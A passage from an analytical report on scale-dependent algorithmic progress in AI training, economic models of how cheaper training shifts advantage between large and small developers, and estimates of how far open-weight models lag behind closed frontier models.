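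$$L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}, \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives the gain for a transformer trained with $C$ FLOP:

$$\text{gain}(C) = \left(\frac{39.7}{86.2}\right)^{1/0.067} C^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx 9.4 \times 10^{-6}\, C^{0.388}$$

The gain is about 6× at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 23× at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. It grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute, entirely because the two exponents differ.

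The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. An influential 2020 rule, known as Kaplan scaling, put most of any added compute into model size. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the model and the text should grow at similar rates. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 in a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP, but by about 7 at $10^{23}$.

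For a run of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for 2023 budgets, the gains since 2012 break down as follows.

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the total (in logarithms) | Does the saving grow with the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% | Yes |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% | They assume not |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% | |

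Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× they set out to explain. They suggest that the gap might come from better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, many small innovations, or an error in their own exponents.

The last possibility is serious because their experiments went up to only about $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the table extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. When they changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curve fixed to the loss measured at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The paper is also inconsistent about the total, giving 6,930× in the abstract and 3,360× in the text. A direct check would require training an LSTM with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, which no one has a good reason to fund. Few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

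The total is therefore accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The claim that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported, because the growth is visible within the tested range and both curves fit well. It also explains why *Algorithmic progress in language models* put the transformer's gain at only 7.2× (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×), using a single factor for all sizes. If the real advantage kept growing as developers trained larger transformers, a method that allows only one factor would count that growth as the effect of later inventions. Byrnes (2026) describes the extreme case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If the advantage were ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's, the record would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years even if no one had invented anything.

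### What a small developer gains

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates this difference in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' work, it gives a gain of 21,400× by 2025 for developers who kept up with the frontier, and 155× for someone whose runs stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP throughout. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms may have contributed only 20× in a decade, less than the 32× they attribute to faster chips.

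This is only partly reassuring, because a dangerous model from 2023 or later was almost certainly already a transformer trained with something close to the Chinchilla rule. Neither of the two big changes therefore reduces the compute a small group needs to match it. Gundlach and colleagues attribute to later designs a constant 2× efficiency gain over an ordinary transformer. If these were the only sources of progress, the compute needed to match recent models would barely be falling. Yet Scher's median for models from 2023 to 2025 was a fall of 16× a year. Most of that must have some other cause, unless the compute estimates are badly wrong.

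The mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text, may be a third improvement whose benefit depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assign it a constant 2× gain, a figure they took from other papers. Forethought cites two studies with higher estimates, 7× at $10^{22}$ FLOP in one and 20× at $10^{20}$ FLOP in the other. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute. If they are right, this design, like the other two improvements, helps large developers most.

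DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses this design. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares its final training run, which took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, with the 30.8 million hours on more powerful H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B. Josephson credits the mixture of experts, a more compact form of attention (the mechanism that relates the words in a text to one another) and lower-precision arithmetic, and he considers the most important of these dependent on large-scale compute. The comparison shows that a developer short of chips can reduce the chip-hours needed by a factor of about ten, though not how much each technique contributed or how much of the saving came from data. The final run still cost over $5 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the expert team behind it had already built earlier versions, so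 it is better evidence about what a well-run company or a state could do than about what a criminal group could.

Josephson's team sorted past advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt in small runs. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5× on a model with 165 million parameters, while multi-query attention, a compute-dependent method, gave no gain in training. One of the three, FlashAttention, makes the same arithmetic run faster, so part of the 3.5× is presumably a saving in time rather than FLOP. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He reaches the same conclusion as Gundlach and colleagues, but on weaker evidence, because his team tested only one model size and relied on published work for the large-scale gains.

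All of these experiments are about pre-training, but much of the recent improvement in AI has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever worked. Forethought expects gains from reinforcement learning to depend on scale too, because a small model that almost never succeeds produces few successes to strengthen, but it finds no conclusive evidence. The question matters particularly for hacking, because a computer can check whether an attack on a practice target succeeded.

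Scale dependence hinders only people who train models from scratch, because anyone who uses an open-weight model gets whatever its developer gained from training at large scale.

### Better data

Algorithmic progress includes gains from better data, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer. Beren Millidge (2025) goes further in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, arguing that data accounts for a large part of what people credit to algorithms. He says few truly algorithmic improvements of recent years have had a massive effect. The main exceptions he gives are reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and an extra training stage between pre-training and post-training, and both depend heavily on data. He bases these claims on his experience in the field, not on measurements.

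Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can't settle this, because they trained every model on the same collection of web text and scored it on how well it predicted more of that text. Better data should show up mainly in what a model can do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, designed an experiment to test it:

1. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb.
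2. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text with $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and looked for the best model size at each budget.
3. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.
4. They calculated how much compute each newer recipe or text collection saved compared with the 2019 version.

At $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by 12.0×, and six years of better recipes cut it by 3.7×. Based on the combined annual rate that Patel and Han report, the two together cut it by about 15×, again less than the 44× that multiplying the two savings would give.

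This result is more worrying than Gundlach and colleagues' where small developers are concerned, because someone else has already collected and filtered the text, and anyone can use it. The gain also appears in runs of $10^{19}$ FLOP, which cost about $22 under the assumptions used earlier for the cost formula. It may be largest in small runs. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can absorb almost anything and would run out of carefully filtered text and have to repeat it. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but hurt at high enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues' figure for better data is only about 3×, from published comparisons at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP. This would fit a gain that shrinks with scale, although the datasets and tests also differed.

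It is unclear how far the 12× figure applies to dangerous skills. The Pile, a collection that includes code, scientific papers and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks mostly test everyday English. The Pile might well do better on a coding test. Most of the newer collections are also better selections from the same web crawl, and the gains from better selection are limited. The experiment left out text that companies pay experts to write, which a small group can't simply download. Byrnes believes that companies spend billions of dollars a year on such data.

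Byrnes also offers a rough check using nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, while the original cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold fall came from cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), more efficient use of the chips (2.5×) and better data (8×). He chose these numbers to fit the total and says he is no expert, so they show only that the data explanation is plausible. The 600-fold fall itself is solid evidence that a project with a small budget can benefit a good deal from progress since 2019.

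### Distillation

The experiments above all trained their models from scratch, so none includes distillation, which can save more compute than any of them measured. In the examples from the first section, the savings come to about 33× for DistilBERT and nearly 2,000× for the 8-billion-parameter model, excluding the compute used for the teacher.

Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the price of running a model at a fixed level of quality has fallen about threefold a year. As the largest models improve, they make better teachers, so small models reach levels that used to require large ones. Distillation therefore mostly passes on progress made elsewhere. If the best models stopped improving, the small models would soon approach their quality, and the gains would stop unless distillation itself improved.

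### Finding new methods

Using a published method takes much less compute than discovering one, but the compute needed for discovery affects how long the savings will continue. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more hardware than eight H100s. A quarter needed negligible compute because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and could be tested without training a whole model. The transformer took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, roughly $90 of computing at the prices used earlier.

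This doesn't fit well with Josephson's view that developing and validating the largest advances takes a great deal of compute. The transformer benefits large runs most, but it already saves about 6× at $10^{15}$ FLOP, so researchers could see its advantage in small runs. Josephson's view fits the Chinchilla correction better, because a saving of 1.2× at $10^{20}$ FLOP is easy to miss. Developers went on using the older rule for two years.

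Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that a method holds up at scale, so an innovation probably took more compute in total, perhaps much more. He also covers only open models. Among the innovations that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5× a year. If that continued, the typical one would take $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2028. Barnett thinks limits on compute at that level might slow progress, but he expects limits at past levels to have little effect.

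Gundlach and colleagues expect progress to slow if compute stops growing, since most past gains came from methods that pay off in larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts their evidence and illustrates the problem with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability is

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. A developer with $T = 10$ gets a capability of 100 once $A$ reaches 10, and still gets 100 if $A$ rises to 1,000. For a developer with $T = 1{,}000$, the same rise in $A$ increases capability from 10,000 to a million. In this world a small developer gains nothing from the leaders' discoveries.

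The paper then offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. They had little reason to look for methods that work well with little compute, but they might start looking if compute became scarce, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett similarly suggests that strict limits on compute could push researchers towards methods that take less compute to develop and are more useful in small runs. No one has tested this. If it is right, the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale is a poor guide to what small developers could gain in future, because it comes from a period when the best-funded researchers were mostly working on methods for large runs.

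## Models of who gains when capabilities get cheaper

Cheaper training helps everyone who trains AI models, though not equally. A small group can afford a capability it couldn't before, while the largest developer can use the same savings to get further ahead. Simple economic models of this process differ on whether small developers ever catch up, mainly because they are built on different assumptions about the value of extra compute.

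### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of the improvements in methods and chips that make training cheaper. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance.

In one illustration, a large developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some dangerous capability. As training gets cheaper, the large developer reaches the capability first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large developer is well past it and may have found another dangerous capability. Everyone gets the same performance per dollar, so whoever spends the most is always furthest ahead.

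The time between the first and the last of them is the defenders' warning. If one developer's budget is $R$ times another's, and better methods and chips together cut costs by a factor $G$ each year, then

$$\text{warning in years} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

If the large budget is a thousand times the small one and chips improve by 1.3× a year, the warning is 5.1 years when algorithms improve by 3× a year, 2.7 years at 10× and 1.6 years at 60×. These three rates of algorithmic improvement are the low, central and high estimates based on past models. In that time, governments could restrict laboratory equipment or require checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and defenders could use the better model to find software vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models do.

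### How the warning can fail

The argument rests on three simplifying assumptions: budgets stay constant, everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and people use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three in the extended version of their paper.

Relaxing the first two assumptions usually lengthens the warning. Large developers have increased their spending much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Large developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 when it published the model, but revealed almost nothing about those of GPT-4. When a developer keeps a new method secret, others get it only through a leak, through employees who change companies, or by discovering it themselves. A warning that depends on secrecy is fragile,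 however, because one leak can give a rival several years' worth of savings at once.

The third simplification leaves out the possibility that the developer releases the model's parameters or someone steals them, which would be the quickest way for the warning to end. Pilz and colleagues consider states, competitors and major terrorist groups capable of attempting such theft. The developer may also fail to notice the capability until the model is widely available, in which case defenders get no warning.

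Performance ceilings reduce the leader's advantage more gradually. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit classifier is now worth very little. Once the leader is near the ceiling, cheaper training mostly helps the followers. The leader can still run many more copies of its model than the followers can, which may be enough for some kinds of defence.

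Some harms are hard to offset even with a much better model. For example, Pilz and colleagues note that a stronger protein predictor might not yield a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They expect biotechnology to favour attackers for this reason. Advance warning of a dangerous capability is then useful mainly for keeping it, or the materials needed to use it, from people who would misuse it.

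### Diminishing returns and the fixed budget

In Pilz and colleagues' basic model, the leader stays ahead unless it reaches a ceiling or returns diminish quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that returns do diminish quickly enough, even for a leader whose spending grows exponentially. They compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every training run, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times more each year. Chips improve by 1.4× a year and algorithms by 2.8×, for both of them. The loss of each developer's model follows a scaling law:

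$$L = 1.7 + 1070\,C^{-0.155}$$

$C$ is effective compute, and \$1,000 initially buys $10^{20}$ FLOP. The meek developer's $C$ grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. Neither developer's loss can fall below 1.7, so the gap between their losses must eventually close.

| Years from start | Leader's budget | Meek developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
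| 3.3 (widest gap) | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The last budget is about the size of the world economy, so no one will spend it. But the gap would close even sooner if the leader's budget stopped growing, so this matters less than it seems to. The timing depends more on the exponent. With the smaller exponent from older scaling laws, the gap takes about ten years to reach its widest point.

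A loss gap of 0.01 is harder to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with a 5% chance of error, which model predicts it better. Their formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap is widest, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. They take the increase as a sign that the models are becoming indistinguishable, but 220 tokens is less than a page. A small difference in average loss can also hide a large difference in some rare skill. For instance, a model that learns arithmetic improves its predictions only for the few tokens that involve sums.

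They also consider tasks with several steps that must all succeed. The more steps there are, the longer the leader keeps its advantage. This applies to cyberattacks and laboratory work, where one failed step can ruin the attempt.

The paper's own data offer limited support. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens to use, the best have been catching up with the best models overall. But some models in that group were very expensive to train, so the trend is weak evidence of what someone could train for $1,000. When Gundlach and colleagues used parameter counts as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they call the result inconclusive.

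They are also unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The argument assumes that models approach a fixed target, the distribution of human text. A model that practises hacking against computers that grade its attempts has no such target and may keep acquiring new skills.

### Whether the capability has a ceiling

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues narrowed the claim. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, keep the exponentially growing leader and the fixed-budget follower but consider any measure of performance, not just loss. If the measure has an upper limit, the gap always closes in the long run. If it has no limit, then under mild conditions the gap closes only when performance $P$ satisfies

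$$\lim_{C \to \infty} \frac{P(C)}{\ln \ln C} = 0$$

This condition is very hard to meet. When compute rises from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, $\ln \ln C$ rises only from 3.88 to 4.05, and $P$ has to grow even more slowly. The leader therefore keeps or extends its lead on most measures without a ceiling.

The two papers thus differ over whether the capability has a ceiling when measured in the terms people care about. The same skill can have a ceiling on one measure and none on another. For example, a model might fail each step of a task with probability $\epsilon$. Its success rate on a fixed task can't exceed 100%, but the longest task it completes with probability $q$ has about $-\ln(q)/\epsilon$ steps, which grows without limit as $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

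Fogelson and colleagues publish the code for an illustration based on time horizons. The leader's time horizon, the length of task it completes with 50% success, doubles every seven months, and the follower moves along the same curve at 55% of the speed. Five years after they start level, the leader has a 96% success rate on one-hour tasks and the follower 69%. After ten years, both are above 97%. Between years five and ten, however, the gap between their time horizons grows from about 35 hours to more than 14,000. Fogelson and colleagues call these curves stylised estimates, not forecasts. With a faster doubling, the same pattern would appear sooner.

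Who gains when a dangerous capability gets cheaper depends on how the harm happens. If most of the harm becomes possible once a model can guide a novice through a key procedure, further improvement adds little, and small developers eventually reach that threshold too. Fogelson and colleagues treat reliably reproducing a software vulnerability as another such threshold. But an attacker who has to outpace defenders has no fixed threshold to reach, because the defenders' models keep improving. The number of targets someone can attack at once may also have no practical limit.

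Catching up can also take a long time. At 55% of the leader's speed, the follower takes 9.1 years to reach what the leader reached in five, and 18.2 years to reach what took the leader ten. The warning time therefore grows from about four years to about eight. Scores on any fixed test still converge, so small developers can catch up on older dangerous capabilities while falling further behind on new ones.

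### Cheaper training and total spending

The lead keeps growing only if the leader's budget keeps rising. An essay from Epoch AI argues that AI companies will need more chips as algorithms improve, contrary to what many commentators expected when DeepSeek showed how cheaply it could train V3. Better algorithms make a very large training run more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a better model. They also make AI services cheaper, so customers buy more of them, especially if the services can replace human labour.

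More efficient use of a resource can increase total consumption of it, which people often call the Jevons paradox. Epoch AI warns against relying on this analogy for AI. Efficiency has often increased total water use, but better fuel economy in cars mostly just saves money. The key question is whether customers spend more on AI in total when it gets cheaper. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI compute rose by more than three orders of magnitude while algorithms were improving quickly. Efficiency therefore doesn't always reduce spending, but it didn't necessarily cause this rise. Investors may have been responding mainly to what the newest models could do.

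The history of ordinary computers shows how the rise in spending could end. Computers grew from a negligible share of US output in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, but their share then fell even though chips kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI thinks the market had become saturated. It expects AI to avoid this if models become capable of most remote work, but accepts that spending would fall if progress stalled at roughly the level of chatbots. In that case the leader's advantage would shrink while everyone else's costs kept falling.

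Who gains also depends on the kind of improvement. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek's main changes to the V3 design to work at even larger scales, which gives leading developers a reason to spend more, whereas distillation mostly widens access.

### A frontier run on one graphics card

The annual rates give a rough date for the extreme case mentioned earlier, in which a large training run fits on one consumer graphics card. Take a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP and a card with a peak speed of $1.65 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, about that of Nvidia's RTX 4090 from 2022. At 40% utilisation, a year of computing gives

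$$1.65 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 2 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

The run has to shrink about 5,000-fold, which takes $\ln(5000)/\ln(A)$ years if the requirement falls by a factor $A$ each year.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Wait with the same card | Wait if cards also improve 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.8 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 3.7 years | 3.3 years |
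| 60× | 2.1 years | 2.0 years |

An error in the card's assumed speed changes these figures only a little. If the card is half as fast as assumed, the wait is about eight months longer at 3× a year and four months longer at 10×.

Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the year-long run on the same card could begin in late 2030 at 3× a year, in late 2026 at 10×, or in spring 2025 at 60×. The last date has passed, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, still took roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, which would take fifty years on the card. This is some reason to doubt that 60× a year holds over such a long period, though the comparison isn't clean because gpt-oss-20b also learned step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 lacked.

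Three things could break the projection even if the average rate is right. One is scale-dependence. In the training experiments described earlier, the transformer's advantage grew in proportion to $C^{0.388}$. If a future method behaved the same way, its saving would be about 27 times smaller in a run 5,000 times smaller. A method that saved 100× at $10^{25}$ FLOP would save less than 4× on the card. Fogelson and colleagues say that scale-dependent progress doesn't change their results, but those results are about the very long run. It could still add years to the wait. (Better data may work the other way, as it seems to help small runs most.)

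Memory is a more immediate problem. By common rules of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, and the best use of a fixed compute budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. For $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, that means a model with about 4 billion parameters trained on 82 billion tokens of text. A standard training method stores several numbers for each parameter, which takes about 16 bytes, so the model would need about 65 gigabytes of memory. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes. Someone could use lower precision, move data in and out of the computer's main memory, or train a smaller model on more text, with some loss of speed or quality. Mixture-of-experts designs make the memory problem worse because they save compute but still have to store all their parameters. The compute requirement could therefore fall 5,000-fold while the memory requirement falls much less.

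The third obstacle is access to data. The card's owner can't simply download commissioned expert writing, and good practice tasks for reinforcement learning may be just as hard to get. For distillation, buying 82 billion tokens of a stronger model's output would cost over $200,000 at $2.50 per million, and providers usually charge more than that for output, though a narrow skill might need much less text. An open-weight teacher model would avoid the fee, but if it already has the dangerous capability, its user has little reason to train another model.

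Renting the card's year of computing would cost only about $4,400 at the prices used earlier. A home card's main advantage is that no provider can see what its owner is doing. If compute requirements fall 10× a year, a group with a hundred cards would wait two years less than someone with one. The table is a rough guide to when compute stops being the obstacle, assuming that memory and data don't become obstacles first.

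### Cotra's assumption and its revision

Assuming the wrong rate of algorithmic progress can badly distort a forecast, as an influential one from 2020 shows. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford the training compute for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She based the compute requirement on biological comparisons, such as the amount of computation in a human brain, and her central forecast fell in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts her assumed rate of algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, which halves the compute needed about every 2.6 years. It puts the rate measured later at 200% a year, a threefold annual improvement that halves the compute needed every seven to eight months.

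Cotra deliberately chose a slower rate than some measurements she knew of. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image classifiers. She also considered a 2013 survey of six other fields, from which a colleague estimated halving times of 13 to 36 months. She chose the slower rate because researchers had worked directly on those narrow tasks, but no one could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems at once. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other and expected many readers to change it.

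Cotra's reasons were sensible, but she adjusted in the wrong direction for language models. Astral Codex Ten suggests that image classification was by then an easy problem with few improvements left to find, whereas frontier AI still had many. It reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6× a year, but it grew 10.7×. Most of the difference came from algorithms. When John Crox put updated figures into a later version of the model, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. No one can yet check the new rate against the cost of training a transformative model.

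At Cotra's rate, algorithms would have to improve for more than 32 years before the $10^{25}$ FLOP run fit on the graphics card, compared with 7.8 years at 3× a year. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised her model for using single values for such rates instead of ranges. Over ten years, 30% annual progress cuts the compute requirement 14-fold, while 200% cuts it 59,000-fold.

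## How soon open and small models match the frontier

The warning times in the previous section apply to people who train their own models. Everyone else only has to wait until an open-weight developer matches the frontier. For general capability, most recent estimates put open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed ones.

### Measuring the lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures this lag with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not indicate when an open-weight model will reach that score.

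Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for every day in a period and averages the results. It uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months in October 2025, and the average for 2026 so far at four months in May 2026.

The four-month figure depends on what counts as a match. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark data. An open-weight model counts as matching a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, the lag would be six months.

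Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how much this matters. Its ECI is 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level with 153.5 in November 2025, so on best estimates Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But its score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. If the 5% rule counts it as level with GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), which had the highest score until early February, the lag drops to about two and a half months.

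Epoch AI also measured the gap in points, which doesn't depend on the matching rule, and found a gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore a low estimate of how far the open-weight models lag.

In September 2026, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla fitted trends to measurements by METR, a research non-profit, of models' time horizons, which are the lengths of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take experts. By this fit, closed models have time horizons of 8 to 12 hours, and time horizons double every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every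 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. That is hard to believe because the developers of open-weight models are mostly following, so their faster growth is probably temporary. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

### How the choice of test changes the answer

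*How far behind are open models* (2026) compares open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model to pass a threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones 4.3 months later. The lag is now four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions aren't publicly available.

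| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, since January 2026 | 4 months; 6 with strict matching |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
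| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |

The most likely reason for the difference between public and private tests is that open-weight developers tune their models to the public ones, or fail to filter the questions out of their training data. Some of the difference may come from how the private tests are run. Testers often reach Chinese models through third-party hosts to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI has also had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may inflate closed models' scores. *How far behind are open models* nevertheless suggests that the gap may be even larger on real work, because the big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from customers. That seems plausible, but no one has measured it.

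The measured gap between open and frontier models can change even within a single index when its tests change. In July 2026, Moonshot's newest open-weight model, Kimi K3, was three points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. After Artificial Analysis switched to a different set of tests in September, Kimi K3 was nine points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Part of the increase comes from the newer Claude model, and scores from the two versions of the index aren't comparable. Moonshot's own selection of 35 benchmarks is more favorable to Kimi K3, which leads Fable 5 on 12 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

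Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models* finds that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since on both public and private tests, whereas Mozilla's fitted rates imply that it is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap moves in cycles, which could explain such conflicting findings. A leading developer jumps ahead with a new approach, such as training models to reason step by step, and others then work out what it did and catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues find that the time open-weight models take to match the first closed model of the new kind halves with each cycle.

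Results on a coding benchmark called WeirdML give some support for this. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it, but a capable open reasoning model appeared only four months after o1-preview. The halving is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Cloutier and colleagues have only three cycles to compare and concede that choosing the models for each is subjective. An open model that matches the first model of a new kind may also still trail the best one available by then.

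All of these figures measure the lag backward from the release of an open-weight model. Defenders would rather know how long today's best closed model will stay unmatched, but nobody can measure that until an open-weight model matches it. Dating each gap by the closed model's release wouldn't help, because the only recent models in the data would be those matched quickly, and the lag would seem to be shrinking even if it weren't.

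### Open but hard to run

A model that anyone can download may still be too large for most people to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured the model's files at 1,561 gigabytes. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token, but all 2.8 trillion have to be in memory. Holding them would take about fifty of Nvidia's RTX 5090s, a top gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory.

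Estimates of the hardware needed vary widely:

- vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of widely used software for running models, asks for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and more than one machine for heavy use.
- *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes running it on 16 older chips.
- NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* has configurations with 16 to 48 chips.
- Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more.

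The larger numbers are mostly for serving many customers at once. Someone with a single purpose needs only enough memory to load the model, and can rent the hardware. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 for $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day, which many criminal groups could afford but is more than most individuals would spend for long.

Using a copy that someone else hosts is cheaper still, but the user gives up the privacy of running the weights oneself. When Moonshot published the weights in July 2026, Willison (2026) counted seven providers on one marketplace, most of them charging $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

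Models that fit on smaller hardware are weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's report puts the best open-weight model that fits on one server at 52.6 on its chart and the best that fits on one GPU at 40, which are 10 and 23 points below the top. A model that fits on one GPU may still be too large for a home computer. Inkling-Small, from the US company Thinking Machines, runs on a single B300, a data-centre chip, and needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory. The four-month lag therefore applies to people with a rack of expensive chips or an account with a hosting provider.

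### On a gaming card

In its most recent estimate for home hardware, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on one gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. This estimate is about running a finished model, while the previous section covered training one on the card.

Epoch AI first worked out the largest model that fits:

$$\text{memory} = \text{parameters} + \text{cache} + \text{overhead}$$

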